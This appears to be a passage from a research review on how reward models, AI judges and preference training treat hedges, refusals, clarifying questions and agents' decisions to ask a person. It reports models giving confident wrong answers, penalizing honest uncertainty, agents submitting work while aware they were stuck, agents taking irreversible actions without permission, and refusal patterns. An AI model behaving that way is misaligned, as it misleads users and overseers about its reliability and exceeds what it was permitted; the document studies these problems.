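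Users' immediate reactions don't account for harm to other people, which is the reason for many refusals, and they come before the user knows how things turned out. *Is That Clear?* cites experiments in which prompting people to think harder made them rely less on bad AI advice, although they liked those prompts less. In its own results, people were happier with an assistant that asked questions, but they checked its work less. Immediate reactions can therefore make a deferring response look better or worse than it is.

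The two sides are easier to reconcile when it is clear who bears the consequences. A refusal inconveniences the user but may spare somebody else harm, so user ratings are a good guide to how a model should refuse but not to when it should. With a clarifying question, the user usually bears the inconvenience and also gets the benefit, so their rating deserves much more weight, provided that they give it late enough. Even the end of the conversation may be too early, because someone who has accepted a recommendation for a smart lock may not find out that it doesn't meet the one-week deadline until the week is over.

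## Tests of reward models and AI judges

Reward models are much easier to test than people. Researchers can write the same answer as "250 mg" and as "I'm not sure, but 250 mg", compare the two scores, and repeat this for thousands of questions. If they know the right answers, they can also check whether the model penalizes a hedge less when the answer is wrong. The main weakness of this method is that a hedge adds words as well as doubt. As a control, researchers can add a phrase that expresses confidence to the same answer, which makes it longer without adding doubt.

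### An early reward model

Zhou and colleagues ran an early version of this test on the OpenAssistant reward model, whose training data they had also examined. They used 183 question-and-answer pairs about capital cities and 30 phrases that language models commonly use. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, those with strengtheners 0.82 and those with weakeners −1.86.

Raters in the training data had ranked the three styles in the same order, but only by margins of 8% or 9%. The reward model's margins were far larger. It scored plain statements 5.89 higher than weakeners, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means the plain statement should win 99.7% of the time.

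That figure probably exaggerates the penalty. Zhou and colleagues describe the scored responses as phrases such as "I think it's", apparently with no city at the end, so the model may have been scoring unfinished sentences. Strengtheners lost 3.21 points, more than half as much as weakeners, so the model may have penalized responses largely for adding any such phrase.

### Confidence scores on identical responses

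Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, expressed confidence in numbers instead of phrases. They took pairs of responses, one better (chosen) and one worse (rejected), from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. To the end of each response they added a line such as "Confidence: 2", picking low scores at random from 0 to 3 and high scores from 7 to 10. Before the prompt, they added an instruction to rate confidence in the response's "accuracy or helpfulness". They then ran four comparisons.

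| Comparison | Better choice | What the reward models did |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen against rejected, with no confidence scores | Chosen | Usually preferred the chosen response |
| Chosen with low confidence against rejected with high confidence | Chosen | Preferred the rejected response much more often than before |
| The same chosen response with high and low confidence | High | Preferred high |
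| The same rejected response with high and low confidence | Low | Preferred high |

The third and fourth results together show that the models favored high confidence whether or not the response was good. The third alone would be reasonable, since a good response deserves confidence. The second result shows that the preference for confidence could outweigh real differences in quality.

In their main test, Leng and colleagues tested a conventional reward model and Tulu-2-DPO, a chat model trained with DPO, using the latter's implicit rewards as scores. Both had the same bias, which supports Zhou and colleagues' expectation that switching to DPO would not avoid the problem. All the other reward models Leng and colleagues tried were also biased, to varying degrees.

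The bias weakened when they removed the instruction about confidence, which told the reward model that a high number meant an accurate or helpful response, so some of the bias may have come from that instruction. A rejected response also isn't necessarily wrong. One of their examples is a short, sensible answer about how to detail a car, and its writer had no obvious reason to have low confidence in it. Wrong answers to factual questions make a cleaner test.

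### Right answers with a hedge and wrong answers without one

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran that test on about 27,000 questions in mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and reasoning. The plain version of each answer began "The answer is", and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a reward model able to answer the questions should follow this ranking:

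$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ is an incorrect answer, and $+U$ marks an answer that expresses uncertainty. A hedge should never raise the score of a correct answer or lower the score of an incorrect one.

The ranking also gives a model in training a reason to hedge only when it is unsure. Let $a = r(I+U) - r(I)$ be the reward gained by hedging a wrong answer, and $b = r(C) - r(C+U)$ the reward lost by hedging a right one. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, hedging raises the expected reward when

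$$(1-p)\,a > p\,b$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the model should hedge whenever it is less than 50% likely to be right. If $a$ is three times $b$, the threshold rises to 75%. If the reward model scores wrong answers lower for hedging, $a$ is negative. A model that also loses reward for hedging right answers should then never hedge, however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues reached the same conclusion about abstaining when answers are graded only as right or wrong.

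Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Four were recent, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a standard leaderboard. The fifth, DeBERTa, is the older model that Zhou and colleagues had examined. The first two columns of figures below are averages over the four sets of questions. The last column shows how much less often each model scored the right answer above a wrong one after the researchers added a hedge to the right answer.

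| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beat the same answer without a hedge | Hedged right answer beat plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |

All five models were biased toward unhedged wrong answers, and adding a hedge to the right answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Three of the models, including the one at the top of the leaderboard, did worse than chance, ranking the hedged right answer first less than half the time.

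A reward model can't reward a warning on a wrong answer if it fails to identify the answer as wrong, which explains some of these results but not all. When neither answer had a hedge, Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the right answer first about 73% of the time. If its scores for hedged answers had been consistent with that ranking, it would have preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer in most of those cases, instead of 5%.

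Fein and colleagues also found that Skywork-Llama-8B penalized hedging almost regardless of whether it had ranked the answers to a question correctly. On MMLU, the set of academic questions, it scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time when its ranking was correct and 98.6% of the time when it was not.

AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with especially plausible wrong options. It preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time, as the ranking requires. It also preferred the plain version of a right answer 85% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, but only 24% of the time when it had not. So a reward model's preference for hedging can depend on how it rates the answer, though this model's did so much less on the other three sets. It starts from the same Llama 3.1 base as Skywork-Llama-8B,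 which suggests that the difference between the two comes from their reward-model training.

DeBERTa's smaller losses might mean that newer reward models penalize hedges more, but length could also explain the difference. In a separate test with mathematics answers, DeBERTa strongly favored longer responses, while the newer models tended to penalize them. The hedge added about seven words to a very short answer, which could have raised its score from DeBERTa and lowered its scores from the others. Fein and colleagues didn't test a similarly long phrase expressing confidence, so it's unclear how much of the penalty comes from expressing doubt.

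Reward models may respond more sensibly to a short confidence label than to "I'm not entirely sure", much as people reacted better to a range than to an adviser who said they were "not sure". In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right answers and noted which label each reward model preferred. They then measured the correlation between this preference and whether the model had ranked the answers correctly, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest correlation, 0.35, although it had penalized the verbal hedge almost everywhere. DeBERTa's was 0.001.

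Both groups of researchers also propose corrections, and Fein and colleagues could remove most of the hedging penalty without retraining the models.

### AI judges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* found a similar bias in some AI judges. Five language models did the same task as the study's human judges, who had a reference answer and almost ignored hedges. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain but only 73.7% after the researchers added hedges. For Llama-3-8B, the figure fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. The effect was small for Llama-3-70B, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged answers than the plain ones.

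Hedges also made most of the judges better at rejecting wrong answers, but only because the judges rejected more answers, right or wrong. With hedges added, Llama-3-8B rejected 87% of GPT-4's wrong answers, up from 47%. Combining the results for right and wrong answers would partly hide the bias.

Some weakeners expressed strong doubt. One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gave a name. A strict grader could treat this as declining to answer, though the people in the study evidently didn't.

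In a second task, each judge saw a right and a wrong response to the same instruction and picked one. The wrong response was always plain. The table shows how often each judge picked the right response, depending on what the researchers had added to it.

| Judge | Nothing added | Strengthener added | Weakener added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 67.4% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 83.3% | 72.0% |
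| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 89.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.9% | 88.3% |

Strengtheners did between a third and a half as much damage as weakeners. The judges therefore penalized added phrases in general, as the OpenAssistant reward model had, but they penalized expressions of doubt more. GPT-4o lost only 5 points here, compared with 19 when it graded GPT-4's correct answers one at a time. Perhaps a hedge matters less when the only alternative is a wrong response.

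All five judges date from 2023 or 2024. The stronger ones changed fewer verdicts, so current judges may be less biased, but GPT-4o's results on the first task show that a strong judge can still be biased. Changing the judges' prompts reduced the bias somewhat but did not eliminate it.

The bias was large enough to reverse a comparison between two models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added weakeners to GPT-4o's responses without otherwise changing their content, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

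A model that hedged every answer would deserve some penalty, since the user couldn't tell from its hedges which answers to check. But the result also matters for models that hedge selectively. If the loss is proportional to the share of responses with a hedge, GPT-4o would lose its lead by hedging about a quarter of them. A developer who used such a comparison to choose between versions of a model could easily discard the more honest one.

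### Scores for different kinds of refusal

Reward models differ much more in how they score refusals. Zheng and colleagues also had five reward models, and GPT-4o as a judge, score the five response styles that their participants had rated. They used 45 seemingly harmless requests and 440 seemingly harmful ones. Each request appeared in three versions, with no stated motive, an innocent motive or a malicious one.

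For the harmless-looking requests, most reward models favored full or partial compliance when the motive was innocent, but switched to direct refusals and refusals with an explanation when it was malicious. The models were far more sensitive to motive than the participants, who were happier with full compliance even when playing someone malicious. Real chatbots are rarely told the user's motive so clearly.

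For the harmful-looking requests, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first regardless of motive, while others ranked it lower. A chatbot could therefore learn to refuse more or less often depending on which reward model is used to train it.

Reward models often scored partial compliance lowest among the alternatives to full compliance, although users liked it best. Several models ranked a flat "I can't answer that" first when the user's motive was malicious. Zheng and colleagues see this as a conflict between reward models and users, and suggest that it helps explain why chatbots seldom comply partially.

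The reward models' preference for flat refusal over partial compliance may be justified. Partial compliance is vague and hides what it leaves out, so it is a poor answer to an innocent request and a less honest response to a malicious one than an open refusal. A penalty for vague wording would also fit the scores. The decisiveness hypothesis predicts a similar penalty, but here it would favor a deferring response, because a flat refusal is short and definite.

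The scores have two further limits. Zheng and colleagues put each model's scores on a common scale, which makes rankings easy to compare but doesn't show how strongly each model preferred one style. All the responses were harmless, so a reward model that favored full compliance was not rewarding dangerous instructions.

AI judges are easier to compare directly with people. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to judge the Arena pairs that visitors had judged in his earlier study. Visitors declared far more ties than the AI judges did, which would make raw win rates misleading, so the table shows the win rate for each kind of response with ties excluded.

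| Response | Arena visitors | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 44% | 48% | 45% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The AI judges agreed fairly closely with visitors except about ethical refusals. Visitors liked these least, while both judges preferred them to technical refusals. The same reversal appears in a regression that accounts for the length of a response, its similarity to the prompt and any refusal or disclaimer in the rival response. Ethical refusals still lost more often than they won with both judges, but the judges disliked them less than visitors did.

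Pasch suggests that the judges treat ethical refusals as responsible behavior because developers train these models to value safety. The gap could also arise because visitors wanted the content they had asked for, while the judges had no use for it. Pasch didn't observe how the judges were trained and doesn't claim to have found the cause.

It's also unclear whose verdicts were better, since the refused requests included both harmless and toxic ones.

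### Questions and hand-offs

Recent research on clarifying questions has mostly built new rewards for asking them. Direct tests of how existing reward models score a question compared with an answer are hard to find. However, the new rewards do show how easily scoring can discourage questions.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) presents a method for evaluating models on ambiguous requests, with a penalty for irrelevant questions. The paper notes that if the penalty stayed constant throughout a conversation, models would do better by making assumptions than by asking, so the penalty starts low and grows as the user reveals more information.

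*When and What to Ask* (2026) removes information from questions so that a model has to ask for it, and an AI judge checks each turn. The model loses 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking a question that covers nothing on a checklist. It gains 0.8 for a question that covers at least one item and 1 for a question that covers them all. Even a useless question therefore scores 1.2 points more than a premature answer. This makes sense when every request lacks something important, but on ordinary requests the same reward could teach a model to ask needless questions.

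Neither reward can show how a standard reward model would score "How old is she?" A fair test would need matched requests that differ only in whether they include the detail being asked for. A reward model that accounts for the purpose of a question should score it above an answer only when the detail is missing.

None of these studies scored a hand-off to a person, and a reward model given only text couldn't detect whether that person, such as a pharmacist, was available to take over.

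### Whether the scores copy people's preferences

The OpenAssistant model is the only one here that researchers compared with its own training labels. It reproduced the order of the raters' preferences and seems to have greatly enlarged the differences, though the unfinished sentences make the size of that increase doubtful. Fein and colleagues didn't compare the reward models they tested with the labels used to train them, so the evidence on whether newer models enlarge the bias is indirect.

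A reward model can score plain answers higher nearly 100% of the time without exaggerating the raters' preference for them. Suppose raters choose hedged versions 47% of the time. A reward model that learned this perfectly would score hedged versions about 0.12 lower than plain ones. If that gap were the same for every question, the plain version would score higher in every matched pair.

The loss of accuracy is more informative because it shows that the penalty for hedging can outweigh correctness. A penalty of 0.12 could reverse a correct ranking only if the right answer scored less than 0.12 above the wrong one. For such a small penalty to lower accuracy by 22.6 points, nearly a quarter of the pairs would have to be that close. This is possible on hard questions, but a larger penalty seems more likely.

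How closely AI judges match people also depends on the task. When a reference answer was available, people ignored hedges, but most AI judges were biased by them. On Arena, where the models had written the disclaimers in their responses themselves, judges and visitors treated technical disclaimers similarly. Tests that insert a hedge into a short answer may therefore exaggerate how much hedges matter in ordinary conversation, where two responses usually differ in many other ways.

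The AI judges penalized ethical refusals less than Arena visitors did, but they penalized technical refusals, which are close to abstentions, only slightly less. If a developer replaced Arena votes with these judges' verdicts, training would discourage ethical refusals less but would still discourage the model from admitting ignorance almost as much.

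## Models compared before and after preference training

If reward models penalize hedges, models trained on their scores should hedge less than copies saved at earlier stages of training. Developers usually start with a base model, then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, preference training and, in newer recipes, reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

### Hedges

Zhou and colleagues compared three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family: a base model, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF. They also compared base LLaMA-2 models with their chat versions. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, and 40 of the 49 prompt templates asked it to express how certain it was. The base and supervised fine-tuned models produced more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, while the RLHF models did the opposite.

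The GPT-3 comparison is more useful because the LLaMA-2 chat models had been through both SFT and RLHF, and either could have caused the difference. But OpenAI never published the training data for its three models, so they may differ in other ways.

The reversal seems to clash with the preference labels, in which strengtheners lost slightly more often than they won. The prompts may explain this. When the instructions require a statement of certainty, a plain answer doesn't follow them, so the model has to choose between a strengthener and a weakener. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues examined penalized both, but weakeners more. A model trained on its scores would use strengtheners when told to express its certainty, and plain statements the rest of the time. When the prompt contained only the question, about 5% of the answers from nine widely used models included a strengthener or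 weakener.

Two of the smaller chat models, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, were exceptions to this pattern and still used more weakeners than strengtheners. The nine models' wording was still somewhat informative, since 53% of their answers with strengtheners were right, compared with 32% of those with weakeners.

### Questions

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) studied what linguists call grounding acts, which people use to make sure that they understand each other. It counted three kinds: clarifications, which check what the other person meant; acknowledgments, which signal understanding ("I see"); and follow-ups, which ask for more information about something already understood. A question is a clarification if it sounds odd after "OK" ("OK, do you mean soccer?") and a follow-up if it sounds natural ("OK, how old is she?"). Some of what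 earlier sections called clarifying questions would therefore count as follow-ups here.

The researchers took 100 real conversations between people seeking emotional support and the people helping them. At each of the helper's turns, a model read the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next message. GPT-4 then labeled any grounding act in the message. From these labels, the researchers measured how often the model used each act and how well its timing agreed with the human helper's, expressed as a kappa score.

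A repeat of the simulation used ten checkpoints from the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of Mistral 7B and ten from the DPO stage that followed. Agreement showed no trend during SFT but fell for all three acts during DPO. The correlations between DPO training steps and agreement were −0.78 for clarifications, −0.70 for follow-ups and −0.89 for acknowledgments.

These correlations show how steadily agreement fell, not how far. All ten DPO checkpoints come from a single training run, so they are weaker evidence than ten separate runs would be. Agreement can also fall without the model asking fewer questions. The final DPO model asked for clarification in 0.93% of its messages, compared with 0.47% for the SFT model, though both figures are based on a handful of messages.

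The preference labels for Mistral were synthetic, so they don't directly show the effect of human choices. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also tested Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human feedback, including HH-RLHF. One was trained with DPO and another with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF.

| | Base | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | After SFT and PPO |
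|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a follow-up | 15.6% | 15.2% | 11.2% | 12.1% |
| Messages with a clarification | 3.0% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Agreement on follow-ups (kappa) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Agreement on clarifications (kappa) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The human helpers used follow-ups in 27.9% of their messages and clarifications in 3.1%. Preference training reduced the models' rate of follow-ups by 20% to 26%, taking it further from the human rate. The models' rate of clarifications hardly changed, but each clarification figure is based on fewer than 30 messages.

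This is fair evidence that preference training discourages follow-up questions, but weak evidence that it discourages clarifying questions. The setting also matters, because helpers often ask follow-up questions to keep a distressed person talking rather than to get a detail they need before answering.

The synthetic labels suggest how training could have this effect. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred responses and 18.35% of the rejected ones, which implies that responses containing a question were preferred about 43% of the time. As with hedges, these responses may have been rejected because they were worse.

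Models can still ask questions when told to. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary without overdoing it, its rate of follow-ups rose from 11% to 42%, well above the human rate. Its agreement with the human helpers improved much less, so the instruction mostly made it ask more often and did little to improve when it asked.

### The probabilities behind the words

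A model's confidence shows in its wording and in the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Researchers can check whether those probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 includes calibration plots for the model before and after post-training, which is all the training done after the base model. The report became a standard reference for the claim that post-training damages calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when they improve accuracy.

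This result is weak evidence about hedging, because a model could be almost certain of its next word and still write "I'm not sure". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites research finding that, after instruction tuning, the confidence models state in words is better calibrated than their probabilities. A before-and-after plot also combines the effects of every training stage in between.

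In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They counted the wrong answers to which a model gave an average probability of at least 95% per token, or piece of text. Tuning multiplied these errors by 10 to 35. Qwen3-8B's errors rose from 50 to 1,768. It also gave more right answers with high confidence, but the share of its high-confidence answers that were wrong rose from 3% to 26%.

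Part of the increase comes from the chat format, which marks the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant. When Huang and colleagues gave the tuned models the same bare prompts as the base models, the increase shrank by 49% for Mistral-7B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. These results don't support their conclusion that changes to the model itself account for most of the increase.

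They also followed a Llama model through its stages of training. SFT left fewer answers likely, and preference training then increased the top answer's lead over the others. They trace the second effect to the DPO objective. If a pair has only one label, DPO can always reduce its loss further by making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The model could therefore become overconfident even if raters were indifferent to hedging. In support of this, limiting how far the gap between chosen and rejected responses could grow reduced high-confidence errors by up to 35% compared with standard DPO.

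### Abstention at each stage

Tests of abstention give the clearest evidence against a general loss of deferring responses. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that include questions a model shouldn't answer directly, such as how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. Abstention here includes saying "I don't know", expressing uncertainty, asking for the missing detail and pointing out a false assumption, but excludes refusals on safety grounds. An AI judge, which matched human labels 88% of the time, decided whether each response abstained.

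The comparison uses Tülu 3, a family of open models with a published checkpoint after each training stage. The table shows how often the models abstained when they should have.

| Stage | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 49% |
| After SFT | 43% | 57% |
| After DPO | 53% | 67% |
| After verifiable rewards | 51% | 66% |

Preference training with DPO raised abstention by ten percentage points at both model sizes, the opposite of what the decisiveness hypothesis predicts. The models also answered more questions correctly after training.

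Two facts about Tülu's training data limit what this result shows. The preference labels come mostly from an AI judge, so human raters might have pushed the models the other way. The training data also includes examples from CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's sources, and these may have taught the models to abstain on similar questions. The result still shows that preference training can increase abstention if the data favors it.

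The gains did not extend to questions with missing context, like the one about the dog. Tülu's post-training made the 8B model less likely to abstain on these, and abstention dropped sharply during SFT, before any preference training. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contains too few such questions. This matters for assistants like the one on the pharmacy website, because models almost never abstained on a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed all details about the patient.

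### Training on correct answers alone

The last row of the table suggests a cause other than raters' preferences. Training on verifiable rewards, here for mathematics and following instructions, used no raters but still reduced abstention by one or two points.

The drop was much larger in two reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on 46% of the questions where it should have, compared with 66% for the Llama model it was built from. s1.1 abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for the original Qwen model. The average drop, which Kirichenko and colleagues report as 24%, is 24 percentage points, or about a third of the original rate. Both models also did worse on unanswerable mathematics questions, although mathematics was a focus of their training.

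Rewards for correct final answers could cause this even if nobody prefers confident responses. Suppose a model responds to a solvable problem eight times, giving two right answers, four wrong answers and two responses of "I don't know". The right answers score 1 and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.25. A common training method makes responses that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. It therefore discourages "I don't know", and the model learns to attempt an answer because only attempts can earn a reward. If all eight responses score 0, the model learns nothing from comparing them. The habit of attempting an answer can then carry over to questions that have no answer.

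In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded only correct answers, although they invited the model in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. After training, all four models abstained less often on unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8% on one set of mathematics problems. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, the trained models abstained at most 9% of the time. One of the three test sets contained factual questions, so the effect wasn't limited to mathematics.

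The same training increased abstention when the researchers replaced a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The effect on abstention therefore depended on which questions the training included and which responses it rewarded, not on reinforcement learning itself. The test counted only an exact "I don't know", so it would have missed a model that explained what information was lacking.

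This experiment is better evidence about rewards than the comparison of reasoning models, because neither model in that comparison got its reasoning skills directly from reinforcement learning rewards. Both s1.1 and DeepSeek R1 Distill learned from written reasoning. R1 Distill imitated the solutions of a larger model, DeepSeek R1, and reinforcement learning may have shaped those solutions. The two models' new training may also have weakened earlier habits by giving them too little practice at abstaining. Also, not all reasoning models abstain less. OpenAI's o1 scored 66%, close to the 69% for GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model.

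Reasoning models often express doubt while reasoning but still give a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found this in R1 Distill and s1.1. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate but no better at abstaining, and sometimes worse. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models internally register that a problem can't be solved, but their answers don't reflect this.

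This may explain an apparently opposite result in Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. Reasoning training made two instruction-tuned models sound less sure, at least while they were working out an answer. The researchers compared the models with versions fine-tuned on written reasoning from DeepSeek R1. An AI judge rated how decisive each step of the working sounded, from 0 to 1. On graduate-level science questions, the rating fell from 0.96 to 0.58 for the Qwen model and from 0.80 to 0.46 for the Llama model.

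Qwen's confidence on the same questions rose slightly, from 0.91 to 0.93, by one measure based on the models' internal states and probabilities. The extra caution therefore did not reflect greater uncertainty, and the models had apparently picked up phrases of self-doubt as part of the style of reasoning. Someone counting hedges in the reasoning could conclude that a model had become more willing to admit doubt, even though it had become less willing to do so in its final answers.

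### How to isolate the preference labels

Comparing stages shows when a behavior changed, which narrows the possible causes. If abstention falls before preference training starts, as it did for Tülu on questions with missing context, preference labels can't have caused that fall. When a change coincides with preference training, the labels are only one possible explanation, because the stage also brings new prompts, new responses and a different training objective. Its effect may also depend on what the model learned earlier.

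To isolate the labels, researchers could start several copies of a model from the same SFT checkpoint and train them with the same response pairs, algorithm and number of steps. Only the labels would differ:

- The first copy gets the raters' original labels.
- The second gets the same labels, except that a coin flip decides every pair in which one response defers and the other doesn't.
- The third gets coin flips for every pair.

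Comparing the first two copies would show how raters' choices between committed and deferring responses affect the model. The third copy would show how much the training procedure changes the model when the labels carry no information. Each would need several training runs, because the results of a single run can vary by chance.

Movva and colleagues studied refusals by flipping labels on Arena pairs, which made a reward model safer. The remaining step is to train chat models on the original and altered labels and compare how they behave.

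Clarifying questions are so rare in ordinary conversation that even a large change in how often a model asks them could go unnoticed. The test should therefore include many requests that lack an essential detail, and the same requests with the detail supplied. A model has improved if, after training, it stops asking only when the detail is supplied.

This experiment would not show why raters chose as they did. To find out, researchers could train another copy on labels from people who had seen the correct answer or the rest of the conversation. They could then test the rival cause by training half of the copies further on verifiable rewards. If copies with different preference labels then abstained equally rarely, correcting the labels would help little unless developers also changed the later rewards.

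## Tests of whether agents stop and ask a person

A clarifying question in a chat adds one more message for the user, and if the model answers without asking, the user can usually ignore a bad answer. An agent is partway through a task, and if it doesn't ask, it acts. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to clean up the generated files in a Downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the Trash is reasonable, since the user has 30 days to restore it, but the same instruction doesn't give the agent permission to delete the thumbnail permanently. The agent knows exactly which file to delete and lacks only that permission, so an agent can have good reason to ask even when nothing is ambiguous.

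Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. At that rate, an agent would still take about eight irreversible actions in every 1,000.

Escalations also take up the person's time. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a team of agents translated six programs and raised 125 escalations. Another agent, standing in for the user, settled 96 of them. The other 29 reached the person, who spent roughly five minutes on each, or nearly two and a half hours in total. Answering all 125 at the same pace would have taken more than ten hours.

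Asking late can be worse than asking early, because the agent may have to revise work it has already done. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared coding agents that asked all their questions before writing any code with agents that could keep asking as they worked. Of 100 tasks, one model succeeded on 30 only when it asked all its questions first, and on seven only when it could keep asking. For the other model tested, the numbers were 29 and three. However, an agent that can ask only at the start can't ask about problems it discovers later.

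### Gaps that appear during the work

The best-known test of whether agents stop and ask a person is *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 300 coding and database tasks that strong models could mostly solve, and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. One database task refers to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Other tasks contain contradictory instructions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in the south. The researchers kept a task only if models with no way to ask questions solved it at most 5% of the time, so the missing information was practically impossible to guess.

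Each agent had a tool for asking questions of a simulated person, a Llama model that held the answers. Its instructions were to ask this knowledgeable collaborator about anything it couldn't resolve itself. The tool supplied the answer if a question targeted one of the gaps, and otherwise returned "irrelevant question".

The models solved 75–89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information from the start, but 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask. The table gives the results by task type.

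| Model | Tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Database | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Coding | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
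| GPT-5.4 | Coding | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coding | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The share of tasks solved understates how well the agents asked, because a single unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would have a 36% chance of resolving all four at least once. The last two columns are better measures of how well the agents asked.

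An AI judge sorted more than 3,600 failures, and the patterns differed by model family. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing and confidently built on wrong assumptions. Claude detected gaps more often but frequently did nothing about them. In 45% of the failures the judge classed as alignment problems, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Gemini found many of the gaps in database tasks, but its questions there were often too broad. On coding tasks, every model resolved less than 40% of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned ordinary programming practice so well that they fill gaps with whatever is usual.

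Most gaps became visible only once the agent had started work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 11% of the gaps when it saw only the description of a database task, compared with 61% when it could also inspect the database. This fits the results of *SWE-Clar*, where the agents that asked first had already inspected the project's materials. The best time to ask may be after inspecting the materials but before changing anything.

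Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the test's public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with 80%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77%. GPT-6 Astra had 65%, compared with 10% for GPT-5.4. These scores appear to be the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Some older models score higher on the leaderboard than in the paper (Opus 4.6 has 38% instead of 24%), so the test may have changed somewhat. But such a change is unlikely to explain Fable 5.2's 39-point lead over Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard. Two thirds of the tasks are public, and developers may have trained on similar ones.

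The newer models probably still lose some performance by not asking well. Claude Opus 5 scored 57% on this leaderboard, while Scale Labs lists it at 99% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of coding tasks where the agent doesn't have to ask anyone. The two benchmarks use different tasks and different software around the model, so the gap is only a rough guide to that loss.

### How sure a model must be before it acts

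An agent in HiL-Bench can fail a task by asking too little or asking badly, but not by asking too often. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested for both asking too little and asking too often. They gave eight models real decisions that people had made, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether a guest canceled a hotel booking. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

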